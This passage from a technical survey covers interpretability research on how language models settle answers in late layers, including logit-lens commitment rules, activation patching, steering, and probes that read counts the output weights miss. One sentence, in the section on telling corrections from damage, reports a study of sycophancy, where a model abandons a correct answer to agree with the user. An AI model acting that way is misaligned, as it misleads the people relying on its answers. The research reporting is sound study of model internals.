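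An output vector that matches no row of the output weights can still matter to later layers. When Oskin used the output weights to score what one middle component passes to another, the scores had a correlation of −0.02, which suggested no connection. When the scores used the coordinates of the receiving component's own layer instead, the correlation was +0.28. The measure also ignores how strongly each component is active, and this activity accounted for 52% of the variation in contributions.

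To find when this alignment develops during training, Ruscio and Thompson measured how much of the matrices that write to the residual stream in Pythia-410M lies along the 50 directions that the output weights amplify most. The share was at chance level at step 16, peaked at 2.52 times chance at step 1,000 and fell to 1.30 times chance by the last step, 143,000. In other models, the changes from fine-tuning were close to random by this measure, averaging 1.10 times chance. This measure covers only the strongest directions, and Xu's experiments suggest that the weakest ones help decide between closely matched candidates.

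Writing along output rows also affected predictions in tests. Halving what every layer writes along the average output row of a set of target words, such as capitals and chemical elements, made the targets about 20 and 31 times less likely on average in two base Llama models. In tests on Pythia-410M, random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

### When a model fails to avoid a word

Rana used attribution to study what happens when a prompt forbids the natural answer, for example by asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The target here is the forbidden word. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that have one-word answers, both with and without an instruction not to use the answer word. When told not to use the word, the model still used it in 5% of samples if its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% if that probability was at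 least 0.8.

Under the logit lens, the forbidden word's probability stayed near zero through layer 21 (the layers are numbered 0 to 27). Without the instruction, it then rose almost identically for prompts where the model would later succeed and prompts where it would fail. With the instruction, it peaked around layer 25 and then fell in successes, but kept rising in failures. The near-zero probabilities in earlier layers may partly reflect the lens, which matches Qwen2.5 models' final predictions poorly until roughly the last fifth of the layers.

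The figures below show contributions to the forbidden word's logit when the instruction is present. They cover prompts where the word's original probability was at least 0.8.

| Measurement at layer 27 | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the instruction | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Probability with the instruction | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Feed-forward contribution | +9.66 | +12.43 |
| Attention contribution | −1.18 | −0.78 |

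In failures, the feed-forward network pushed 2.77 logits harder toward the forbidden word than in successes, and attention pushed 0.40 logits less against it. Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly the same in both groups. How much the model attended to the instruction did not explain the outcome. It attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

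Some of the difference follows from defining a failure as a case where the model produced the forbidden word. The contributions also don't account for competing words, whose logits the feed-forward network may have raised too.

Rana tested the late layers by activation patching. While the model processed a prompt with the instruction, Rana replaced the state at the answer position with the state from the same prompt without the instruction. Replacing the state at any layer up to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, since later layers could still get the instruction from other positions. In successful cases, replacing the state after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, so much of the suppression was present in the state by then. Replacing it after layer 27 raised the probability by 0.38, but replacing the entire final state necessarily reproduces the result without the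 instruction.

In failures, the same replacements lowered the probability by up to 0.15, as if the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely. This average may not describe the typical failure, because the patching test used about equal numbers of failures from each range of original probabilities, but 438 of the 624 failures in the full set came from the highest range. In that range, the instruction usually lowered the word's probability, though not by enough to prevent the failure. It raised the probability in 27% of all failures.

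Replacing one layer's attention output had a much smaller effect, at most 0.10. The experiment did not replace feed-forward outputs separately, so the evidence for their larger role comes from attribution alone. A feed-forward network's output also depends on the state it receives, so the difference at layer 27 could have started in earlier layers.

### Moving late layers to another model

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tested how much late layers depend on earlier ones by combining parts of a base model and a further-trained version of it. Zhou cut both models at about 60% of their depth and ran all four combinations of early and late layers, with the same final normalization and output weights for all four.

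The comparison starts at the first position where the two models would choose different next tokens. The target is the further-trained model's choice, and the measure is its margin over the base model's choice. Zhou measured how much this margin changes when the further-trained model's late layers replace the base model's, first with the base model's early layers and then with the further-trained model's. The interaction is the second change minus the first. A value near zero means the further-trained late layers work about equally well with either set of early layers, and a positive value means they work better with their own.

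| Further-trained model | Gain with base early layers | Gain with its own early layers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on math prompts | +3.430 | +3.275 | −0.154 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.759 | +2.439 | +1.680 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics. Its late layers strongly favored OpenMath2's choices even when given states from a model without that training. By this test, the change in the late layers was largely self-contained on math prompts, but the interaction was −0.535 on a broader set of prompts.

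The late layers of the instruction-tuned models kept only about 31% of their gain when they followed the base model's early layers. They made the instruction-tuned model's choice the top token in 22.3% of cases, compared with 51.3% after their own early layers. Finding an effect in the late layers therefore does not show that those layers can produce it alone. Similarly, attribution assigns the feed-forward push toward a forbidden word to layer 27, but the size of that push may depend on how earlier layers processed the instruction.

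A mixed model might also perform poorly because its halves use different coordinates. Zhou tested this by fitting a rotation between the two models' states, but applying it barely changed the average interaction, from +1.609 to +1.615 on the prompts held out for this test. The interaction was also positive for all five pairs at every cut tested, from 40% of the depth to the last layer, though it averaged only +0.340 at the last layer.

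Zhou trained two versions of the same base model to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One version learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to made-up codes such as "::DAX::". The interaction was larger with codes than with ordinary instructions, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it was larger in all six pairs of training runs. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers can already interpret a familiar instruction but have to learn what a new code means.

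## At which layer the choice is settled

A researcher who knows which components push toward an answer still needs a rule to find the layer after which the answer stops changing. The rule turns a curve of ranks or margins across layers into a single number. Studies use different rules, which can give commitment depths several layers apart for the same readings.

### Four rules, one set of readings

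Suppose a ten-layer model answers "Paris". The target is the token the model emits, "Paris", and the named rival is "Lyon". The logit lens gives these readings:

| Layer | Top token | Rank of "Paris" | Margin of "Paris" over "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 900 | −1.0 |
| 2 | the | 60 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Lyon | 4 | −1.5 |
| 4 | Lyon | 2 | −1.0 |
| 5 | Paris | 1 | +0.5 |
| 6 | Lyon | 2 | −0.5 |
| 7 | the | 2 | +2.5 |
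| 8 | the | 2 | +1.5 |
| 9 | Paris | 1 | +3.0 |
| 10 | Paris | 1 | +5.0 |

Four common rules pick four different layers:

| Rule | Layer |
|---|---|
| "Paris" first enters the top 5 | 3 |
| "Paris" first ranks first | 5 |
| The margin first reaches 2 | 7 |
| The top token differs from the output for the last time | 8 |

The layer also depends on the settings. With the top 1,000 instead of the top 5, the first rule gives layer 1, and with a threshold of 3 instead of 2, the margin rule gives layer 9. If the researcher compares only the two cities, the last layer whose result differs from the output is layer 6.

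A token can't rank first before it enters the top 5, and the choice can't settle before the token ranks first, so those three events always come in the same order. The margin can reach its threshold at any point, because it compares the token only with the named rival. At layer 7, "Paris" is well ahead of "Lyon" but still behind "the".

Only the last rule measures commitment depth. The other rules can pick a layer after which another token takes the lead, as happens after layer 5. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models that classify the rows of a table, writes the rule as a formula:

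s = min { l : ŷ_k = ŷ_L for every layer k ≥ l }

Here ŷ_k is the top prediction at layer k and L is the last layer. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses the same rule for language models. The formula gives the first layer of the final unbroken run of matching predictions, which is 9 in the example. Other studies report the last layer whose top prediction differs from layer L's, which is 8, so published depths can differ by one for this reason alone.

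This rule needs the final output, so nobody can apply it while the model is still running. It also assigns a depth to every answer, including wrong answers and near ties, because the last layer's top token always matches itself. But if the model samples its token, that token may not rank first even at the last layer, and then the rule gives no depth. The exact layer can also depend on the lens. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) found that prediction depth was among the last readings to stabilize as a lens trained, and among the most sensitive to the random seed.

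A stricter approach compares whole distributions. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) counts a token as settled at the first layer whose probabilities come within a fixed distance of the final layer's. If "Paris" leads with 40% at layer 9 and 95% at layer 10, the top token has settled by layer 9, but the distribution at that layer may still be too far from the final one to count.

At each layer, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal rank the four answer options, average the rank of the option the model finally picks over 100 questions, and take the layer where that average improves most. At that layer, the model may not yet rank its final answer first on many questions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rank at layer 18 was 1.97 on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro, where random order would give 2.5, so the final answer was not yet first on at least 32% of the questions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct,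 the average at layer 25 was between 1.01 and 1.09, depending on the dataset, so the final answer was nearly always first.

The paper describes this layer as unaffected by fine-tuning. It stayed the same in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was Llama on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where it moved from layer 23 to layer 18. The layer also stayed the same when roman numerals replaced the letters that label the options. With numerals, Qwen's accuracy rose from 57% around that layer to 77% at the end, while with letters it rose from 70% to 72%. Accuracy can therefore still rise substantially after the steepest step.

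### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

When a model's preference changes at a late layer, the model may have favored the wrong answer until then. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) looked for such cases with 278 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the answer. Of the pairs, 200 flip a value, 48 use explicit negation and 30 change a permission. An invented pair in this style is "The gate is open. Can you walk through?" and "The gate is not open. Can you walk through?", with "yes" and "no" as the candidate answers.

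At each layer, Deng computes the margin of one answer over the other for both prompts and subtracts:

DiD(l) = margin_a(l) − margin_b(l)

DiD stands for difference in differences. If a model leans toward "yes" by 2 logits whatever the prompt, both margins include the 2 and the subtraction removes it. Suppose the final margins of "yes" over "no" are 4 for the open gate and −4 for the closed one. The final DiD is then 8. If the margins at a middle layer are 1 and 3, the DiD there is −2, the opposite sign. A DiD with the wrong sign means that the prompts push the answer in the wrong directions relative to each other. The model can still get one of the prompts right, as it would here, because it leans toward "yes" for both gates at that layer.

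Deng takes two numbers from each pair's curve. The wrong-dip is the farthest the curve goes on the side opposite its final sign, between 25% and 90% of the model's depth. The commitment depth is the last layer whose sign disagrees with the output, as a fraction of the model's depth. "Wrong" means opposite to the model's final preference, but that is nearly the same as incorrect, because every model answered at least 97% of the pairs correctly.

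Across 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, Deng found that middle layers often favored the wrong answer and later layers reversed that preference. On average, the last disagreement came at 55% to 59% of the depth in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, and at 34% in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. These averages suggest that the preference for a typical pair settled around the middle of the network or earlier, and that only a minority of pairs were corrected in the last few layers, although Deng describes the reversal as coming only near the output.

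*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) suggests one reason a model might temporarily prefer the wrong answer. In its experiments, attention built a representation of the negated answer mainly around layer 14, and feed-forward networks in roughly layers 17 to 25 turned it into the final answer. A reading taken before those later layers could still favor the answer that would be right without the "not". But most of Deng's pairs don't contain an explicit negation.

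The wrong preference might also come from the lens. The dip shrank when Deng used a tuned lens trained on text like the test prompts, and returned when the lens was trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned the later correction. A trained lens can do this, but one fitted to similar prompts may also translate their states more accurately, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

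To test this without the logit lens, Deng copied the hidden state from a middle layer into a neutral prompt and let the model's own later layers produce the output. In the Qwen2.5 models, the transplanted states drove the model toward the wrong token. In Llama-3-8B they hardly did. The dip was 0.72 under the logit lens but 0.023 after transplanting, about thirty times smaller, so the logit lens produced nearly all of Llama's apparent mistake on these pairs. Llama did show a clear dip after transplanting, 0.29, on a second set of 200 pairs that swap who did what to whom.

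After the transplant into the neutral prompt, later layers can no longer use information from other positions in the original prompt. The test therefore shows what the state leads to by itself, which may differ from what the model would have done with it in the original prompt.

Training can change how a model reaches an answer without changing the answer. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on correct outputs alone, and accuracy on new pairs reached 100% while the transplanted dip grew from 0.129 to 0.360. When training also penalized wrong margins in the middle layers, accuracy was again 100%, but the dip fell to 0.043.

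### Turning down the last layers

If late layers correct earlier mistakes, weakening them should expose those mistakes. Deng multiplied everything that the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream by a factor between 1 and 0. At 0, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the original pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. The answers that flipped were mostly on pairs with large dips:

| Model and pairs | Flips in the third with the largest dips | Flips in the third with the smallest dips |
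|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original pairs | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, who-did-what pairs | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, original pairs | 6.7% | 0% |

Deng treats this as causal confirmation that late layers rescue the answer. At a factor of 0, however, the test overlaps with the measurement of the dip. The last layers then add nothing, so the model's output is the logit lens reading after the first 85% of the layers. A pair flips when that reading disagrees with the normal output. The dip covers depths up to 90%, which includes the same reading, so a pair that flips must have a dip of some size. Factors between 0 and 1 make a better test because the last layers still respond to the state they receive.

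Other kinds of damage give more independent evidence. Deng compressed the weights of late feed-forward networks, which still run, but more crudely. In two smaller Qwen2.5 models, pairs with large dips were three to seven times as likely to flip as pairs with small ones. Rounding all the weights to fewer bits flipped pairs regardless of their dips. But removing half of the feed-forward units in middle layers also affected high-dip pairs most, in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A large dip may therefore mark a pair that is fragile under many kinds of damage, whether or not the late layers rescue it. Comparing pairs with equal final margins would help separate these explanations, since a narrow lead is easier to overturn wherever the damage occurs.

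### When the last layers make a prediction worse

A late change can also replace a good prediction with a bad one. *Deeper is Not Always Better* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a third stage after guessing and refining, in which the last layers can disturb the prediction by favoring generic words or words that post-training made more likely. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences.

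*Deeper is Not Always Better* proposes Confident Decoding, a method that can take a token's prediction from a layer before the last. For each token, it searches backward from the last layer for a nearby layer with low entropy, meaning that the probability is concentrated on few tokens, and uses that layer's prediction. The paper reports gains of up to 9.4 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 6.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, in experiments with Qwen3.5, Gemma-4 and gpt-oss models. The method adds less than 2% to the running time.

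These gains show that a layer just before the end can hold a more useful prediction than the last one, but they don't show that post-training is the cause. The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that disturbance from post-training dominates the last stage, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. Choosing the layer with the most concentrated probabilities may also have much the same effect as sampling more cautiously from the last layer. It would help to compare these results with the same search on models without post-training, and with more cautious sampling from the last layer.

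Deng compared models before and after instruction tuning and got a different result. Tuning enlarged the transplanted dip by 0.14 to 0.18 in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more, and shrank it by 0.028 in Llama-3-8B. In those pairs, post-training made the middle layers of Qwen2.5 less reliable, and later layers corrected the answer.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tried to correct errors by contrasting the final scores with those of an earlier layer. It tested 24 versions of the method on 400 questions that models had answered with high confidence, 200 wrongly and 200 correctly. Among versions that kept at least 97% of the correct answers, the best recovered only two to four more answers than it lost. With one version, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model kept just 1% of its correct answers. The paper concludes that for rare facts, the middle layers never held a clear right answer.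 Both this result and the one from decoding at an earlier layer can be right, because the methods differ and recalling a rare fact is a different task from working through a science problem.

### Telling a correction from damage

None of the rules for commitment depth takes the correct answer into account, so they can't show whether a late change helps. To find out, a researcher can compare the earlier and final layers' answers with the correct one for each question. A change from wrong to right is a correction, and the reverse is damage.

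An accuracy curve shows only the net effect of the answers that later layers correct and the ones they spoil. If a model has 60 of 100 questions right at layer 30 and 65 at the last layer, the later layers may have corrected 5 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 20 and spoiled 15. On SuperGPQA, the Llama model that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested fell from 41% around layer 23 to 32% at the end, so its last layers must have spoiled more answers than they corrected. With 100 questions, though, the difference is only about nine answers.

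Counting every question where any layer had the right answer overstates how often later layers replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If an unsure model switches among four options from layer to layer, the correct one will often rank first at some layer by chance. A fair test fixes the rule for choosing a layer before checking the answers, as Confident Decoding does with entropy.

Which answer is correct also depends on the prompt. In Rana's experiments on forbidden words, a late fall in the probability of "Paris" was a correction because the prompt ruled that word out. Without that instruction, the same fall would have been an error. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) combines the logit lens with patching of late layers to study sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user.

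Reading the residual stream once per layer can't show which part of the layer made a change. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the characters in a word, reads the stream before each layer's attention and again before its feed-forward network. If the correct count's score falls between the two readings, attention lowered it.

### Readable, settled and steerable

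A layer where an answer is easy to read may be a poor place to change it. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, compared the two in models that accept text, audio and images, using emotions as the test case. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27, they measured:

- Steering. They added a direction for joy, anger or sadness to one layer's hidden state, and a separate classifier rated the emotion in the text the model wrote. The effect was greatest at layer 19.
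- Readability. A linear probe predicted the emotion in the input. It reached 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20 and its peak at layer 27.
- Entry into the vocabulary's top ranks. Under the logit lens, the word for the emotion first reached the top 50 at layer 23, the median over 90 runs.

The word's median rank was around 10,000 through layer 22 and 2 or better at layer 23, so a different cutoff would have given nearly the same layer. The gap between layers 19 and 20 means much less, because elsewhere in the paper the steering peak moves from layer 18 to layer 20 when the push is stronger. Wang and colleagues had predicted that the steering peak would lie within four layers of the word's entry into the top 50. It was at layer 19, exactly four layers away, so a peak at layer 18 would have contradicted the prediction.

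They repeated the comparison of probing and steering in two other models:

| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In every model, the best layer for reading was at least seven layers away from the best layer for steering, and in MiniCPM the reading layer came first. But steering MiniCPM at four layers at once raised the rated probability of joy by only 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero, so its best layer for steering is weak evidence.

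In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering at layer 27 also raised joy by 0.02, the same as a random direction did. Steering at four earlier layers raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues call this a 26-fold gap, but it compares four layers with one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much as layer 27, with a wide margin of error.

They say that adding a vector at layer 27 fails because the model has already committed to a token. But layer 27 is the last layer, so only the final normalization and the output weights follow it. A vector added there can shift the current scores but can't affect any further processing, whether or not the model has settled on a token. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), which tests whether models can locate artificial changes to their own states, likewise attributes the failure of late changes to a lack of remaining layers.

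Wang and colleagues combine readability and remaining layers in a formula:

steering effect at layer l ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at l − θ) × max(0, L − l − τ)

L is the last layer, and θ and τ are thresholds fitted to each model. Steering should work best where the emotion is already readable and enough layers remain to act on it. The formula's predicted peak matched the measured layer in Qwen2.5-Omni, but was one layer off in Phi-4 and nine off in MiniCPM. Fitting two thresholds to locate a single peak is a weak test, so the failure on MiniCPM is more informative than the two successes.

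A lens may do better than a probe at finding the layer to steer. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, the readings of trained lenses peaked at or next to the layer where an injected state worked best, while those of the logit lens kept rising to the last layer. But in Billa's tests, the logit lens usually indicated the better layer. The relation between a layer's readings and its response to steering evidently depends on the task and the steering method.

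### A first lean and a hidden choice

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) studied a model that has to choose between two conflicting documents. For example, one document may date the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. The model, a 24-layer Qwen with 0.8 billion parameters, often answered from one document without mentioning the conflict.

Three signals of the eventual choice began at different layers, by the median over 30 questions:

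| Signal | First layer |
|---|---|
| Logit-lens margin between the two answers' first tokens | 4.5 |
| Selected feed-forward units | 11.0 |
| Attention alone | 15.0 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the output weights showed the emotion later than the probe did, but here they gave the earliest signal. The difference is partly due to the choice of measure, since a margin can favor one of two tokens while both still rank far outside the top 50.

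The margin at layer 4 or 5 marks only an early lean, because Assefa and Cho could still change the answer much later. They found a direction at layer 13 that separated answers from the two documents almost perfectly on new questions. Without a push, 51.5% of the answers came from the second document. Pushing the state along the direction raised this to 74.7%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Pushing along random directions left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. In Gemma 3 1B, a similar push changed which document the answer came from in only 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random direction.

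Whether the model would disclose the conflict was a separate choice, easiest to read at layer 17, just before the response began. The choice of source was easiest to read later, while the model was writing the answer. Because the layers for the two choices come from different token positions, their order doesn't show that the model chooses a source before deciding whether to mention the conflict.

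### What patching, ablation and steering establish

A lens or probe shows that a state contains a preference. To find out whether the model has committed to it, a researcher has to change something inside the model, and each kind of change tests something different.

Patching tests whether a replacement state is enough to determine the answer, given the rest of the prompt and the remaining layers. If the answer doesn't change, later layers may have overwritten the replacement with information from other positions, as in Rana's patches up to layer 17. Repeating the test at every layer shows where the answer starts to follow the replacement. The answer always follows the replacement at the last layer, so only an earlier change is informative. Patching doesn't show where the preference originated, because a state includes everything that earlier layers have added.

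*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses patching on questions that a model gets wrong after a harmless rewording. It first finds the layer where the top token differs between the two wordings, then inserts states from the original run into the reworded one. The failure is localized if this restores the right answer at particular layers, and spread through the network if it rarely helps.

Patching can also refute an explanation based only on readings. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) began with the conjecture that feed-forward networks in layers 28 to 35 suppressed the wrong answer, but patching their outputs did not support this. The networks with consistent effects, in layers 27, 28 and 31, mainly promoted the right answer.

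Ablation tests whether the answer depends on a component or direction by removing it. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the component had no effect, because later components can compensate for its removal (self-repair). *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that feed-forward networks partly reverse what the preceding layer added. An apparent late correction may therefore be part of this routine reversal, and removing one layer also changes what the next one does.

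A changed answer also needs careful interpretation. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traced a wrong count to particular feed-forward networks. In one test, removing layer 14's contribution changed the wrong answer from 8 to 16 on some prompts and had no effect on others. The correct answer, 10, never appeared. The layer helped produce the error, but it was not suppressing a correct answer.

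*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) deleted the direction of the answer token from hidden states at four depths. This changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on one dataset, with the largest effect in late layers. Some of that late peak follows from the method, because deleting the direction of a token's output row near the end of the network directly removes most of the token's score and leaves fewer layers to restore it. The paper finds no universal rule that answers depend most on late layers.

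Steering tests whether the later layers respond to an added direction. The test needs an equally strong push in a random direction as a control, because any large disturbance can change an answer. A successful test shows that a push of that strength can still reverse the preference, but not that the model uses the direction in ordinary runs.

Failure to steer is harder to interpret, because a strong enough push can change the output at any layer. In the made-up model with output rows (3, 1) for "Paris" and (2, 0) for "Lyon", the normalized final state (2, 1) gives "Paris" a margin of 3. Adding (−2, −2) to this state, after the last layer has finished, moves it to (0, −1), where the logits are −1 for "Paris" and 0 for "Lyon", so the answer changes to "Lyon". A claim that a choice can no longer change at some layer therefore needs to state how strong a push it covers, such as one no larger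 than the typical difference between the states for the two answers.

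## Answers a model encodes but its output weights miss

A probe can sometimes read the right answer from a model's hidden states even when the model answers wrongly. Garcia found a wide gap between the two in counting and traced it to the angle between the direction that encodes the count and the output weights. Qwen3-8B was given short passages that mention an animal one to nine times and asked questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" When the model could choose only among the nine digits, it was right 13.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. A linear probe's estimate, rounded to the nearest whole number, was right 98.7% of the time.

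The probe explained more than 99% of the variation in the true counts. Yet the average absolute cosine between its weights and the output rows for numbers was at most 0.032 at any layer, not far above chance. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count along a direction nearly orthogonal to those rows. Yang and colleagues similarly found high separability and low alignment when they removed the demonstrations from their prompts.

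### How a count can leave the logits unchanged

A change in the count affects a digit's logit only if it moves the final state along that digit's output row. Suppose a model counts the cats in a passage and stores the count in the third number of its final state. The state is (4, 1, 2) for two cats and (4, 1, 3) for three. The output rows are (1, 0, 0) for "2" and (0, 1, 0) for "3", so the logits are 4 and 1 in both cases. The model always answers "2", although a probe could read the exact count from the third number.

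Changing either the output weights or the state can fix this. Changing the row for "3" to (0, −1, 2) gives "3" a logit of 3 for two cats and 5 for three, which puts it on the correct side of 4 each time. An earlier layer could instead add (0, 4, 0) to the state whenever there are three cats, which raises the logit of "3" to 5 with the original rows. Since either change works, a successful repair does not show whether the output weights or the state caused the error.

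### Retraining the rows or the attention weights

Garcia tried both kinds of repair on Qwen3-8B. One retrained only the nine digit rows, which contain 36,864 numbers. The other used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. These matrices, with 7.67 million numbers in total, adjusted the attention queries, which determine the positions each head draws on, and the values, which determine what it copies from those positions.

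| Version of the model | Right digit among the nine | Right digit first in the full vocabulary | Right number in greedy generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention adapted | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

A generated answer counts as correct if the first whole number in it is right. The 83.1% is for a mixture of animal counting, letter counting and addition. In three runs on animal counting alone, adapting attention gave 94.5% to 97.0%.

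Garcia concludes from the 0% that generation needs both better digit rows and a stronger count signal from attention. But if the right digit ranks first in the full vocabulary for 60.3% of prompts, greedy decoding should begin the answer with that digit on those prompts. The two figures must therefore come from differently trained rows or different prompts.

Garcia reached 60.3% by training the digit rows to outscore the strongest non-digit token. In a separate test without that requirement, the right digit beat the other eight digits on 63.5% of prompts, but no digit ever ranked first in the full vocabulary, and the model wrote no digit within eight tokens on any prompt. The original model had written one on 99.7% of the same prompts and was right on 25.5%. The retrained rows must therefore have lowered the digits' scores relative to other tokens.

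When Garcia blocked every token except the digits, the model with retrained rows generated the correct digit 59.2% of the time. The 0% result is therefore weak evidence of a fault in attention. A fairer test would generate text on the same prompts with the rows that reached 60.3% in the full vocabulary.

### Where the fault lies

Retraining the digit rows amounts to training a nine-way probe on the final state and installing it in the output weights. The resulting improvement shows that the final state contains usable information about the count that the original rows miss. Assigning the retrained rows to the wrong digits removed the improvement, so it depended on matching each row to its own digit.

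The new rows, which Garcia trained on the artificial passages, did not generalize to more natural questions in a chat format, where they lowered accuracy from 91% to about 45%. The probe directions for the two kinds of prompt had a cosine similarity of only 0.114, so rows fitted to one kind may not detect the count in the other.

Accuracy with the retrained rows also varied with the count. It was 92% for one animal, 100% for two, 31% for seven and 72% for nine. Garcia attributes the failures to competition from non-digit tokens, because the correct digit ranks lower in the original model's vocabulary when the count is larger. But only digits could be predicted in this test, and 9, the lowest-ranked digit, was not the least accurate. A simpler explanation is that a middle digit can be confused with a neighbor on either side, while 1 and 9 each have only one neighbor.

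The adapted attention weights changed the state that reaches the output. At layer 2, the cosine between the count direction and the output weights' digit rows stayed near 0.01, but at the last layer, the correct digit's median rank under the logit lens improved from about 56,000 to 1. The starting rank is doubtful, because another of Garcia's tests ranked the correct digit between 9th and 93rd in the original model's output. Still, the higher accuracy shows that later layers can convert the count into a form that the original digit rows can decode.

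That does not make attention the faulty part. In a one-run comparison, adapting only the feed-forward networks gave 96.0% accuracy in generation, while adapting the queries and values gave 63.5%. Garcia still favors attention as the explanation because adapting the queries and values gave the correct digit a better rank under the logit lens, 9 compared with 3,384 for the feed-forward networks. But a better rank did not reliably mean better answers, since adapting only the keys, which attention compares with the queries, gave a rank of 1 and an accuracy of just 49.5%.

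### A probe's weights and the direction of the count

The probe weights that best recover a count need not point in the direction the state moves when the count rises. Suppose the state is (c + n, n), where c is the count and n is an unrelated quantity, such as the length of the passage. The weights (1, −1) recover c exactly by subtracting n, but raising c alone moves the state along (1, 0). An output row of (1, 1) has a cosine of 0 with the probe's weights, although its logit, c + 2n, rises with the count.

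*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the direction of movement a pattern, a distinction from neuroimaging. The two directions can differ widely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes that sort states into two classes, and the median cosine between the two was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern almost exactly matched the difference between the two classes' average states, with a median cosine of 0.99.

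Garcia checked for this problem by finding the count direction in four ways in layers 31 to 35 of Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Absolute cosine with the digit rows |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (the main probe) | 0.011 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.016 |
| Difference between average states | 0.038 |
| Direction of greatest variation | 0.040 |
| Random direction | 0.013 |

The difference between average states best addresses the objection, because it estimates the pattern. Its cosine is about three times the random value, although Garcia describes all four cosines as near or below that value. It is also only a third of the 0.115 for a probe that predicts the token the model is about to write, so the control is better evidence of weak alignment than of no alignment. These cosines compare the count direction with single rows of the output weights, but the choice between two digits depends on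 the difference between their rows.

### Averaged states and the final position

The most accurate probe, with an R² of 0.997, used the average of the states at every position where the passage mentions the animal, rather than the state to which the output weights are applied. Averaging can itself create information about the count. If some dimension holds 1 at the first mention and 0 at every repeat, its average over k mentions is 1/k, and a probe could recover k even if no single state contained it. The averaged states gave an R² of 0.977 at layer 0, so averaging may explain part of the probe's accuracy.

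Garcia therefore also probed the last token of the prompt, which the output weights do read. The probe's R² was 0.993 at layer 2 and 0.974 at the last layer, and its cosine with the digit rows was at most 0.014. So for these prompts, averaging does not explain the gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers.

*RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) found the same kind of gap when models were asked how many times an action repeats in a video, up to 20 times. It trained a probe on the last layer's state just before the answer, the same state that produces the model's answer. On exercise videos, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were off by 7.88 on average and the probe's by 3.05. On simple animations, such as a flashing disc, the model was within one of the true count for 17.5% of clips and the probe for 92.5%.

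Two-digit answers can take several tokens, which might put the model at a disadvantage. Khoshnoodi and Bargal also compared the logits of the single-token words "one" to "twenty", and Qwen3-VL-8B gave "fifteen" the highest logit regardless of the count.

In other tasks, some of the information is lost before it reaches the final position, so new output rows could not recover it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* trained probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' accuracy was consistently above 80% at the word's last token and below 80% at the prompt's last token.

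### What a near-zero cosine can show

Garcia's best evidence that the angle matters comes from retraining the digit rows on different material. Training on counting prompts raised the average absolute cosine from 0.007 to 0.028 and accuracy from 24.5% to 51.5%. Training on arithmetic, such as "3+4=7", left the cosine at about 0.010 and lowered accuracy to 18.0%, so seeing more digits was not enough. Garcia's explanation is that training pulls each row toward the average state that precedes its token, and digits usually appear in dates and lists, where no count is involved.

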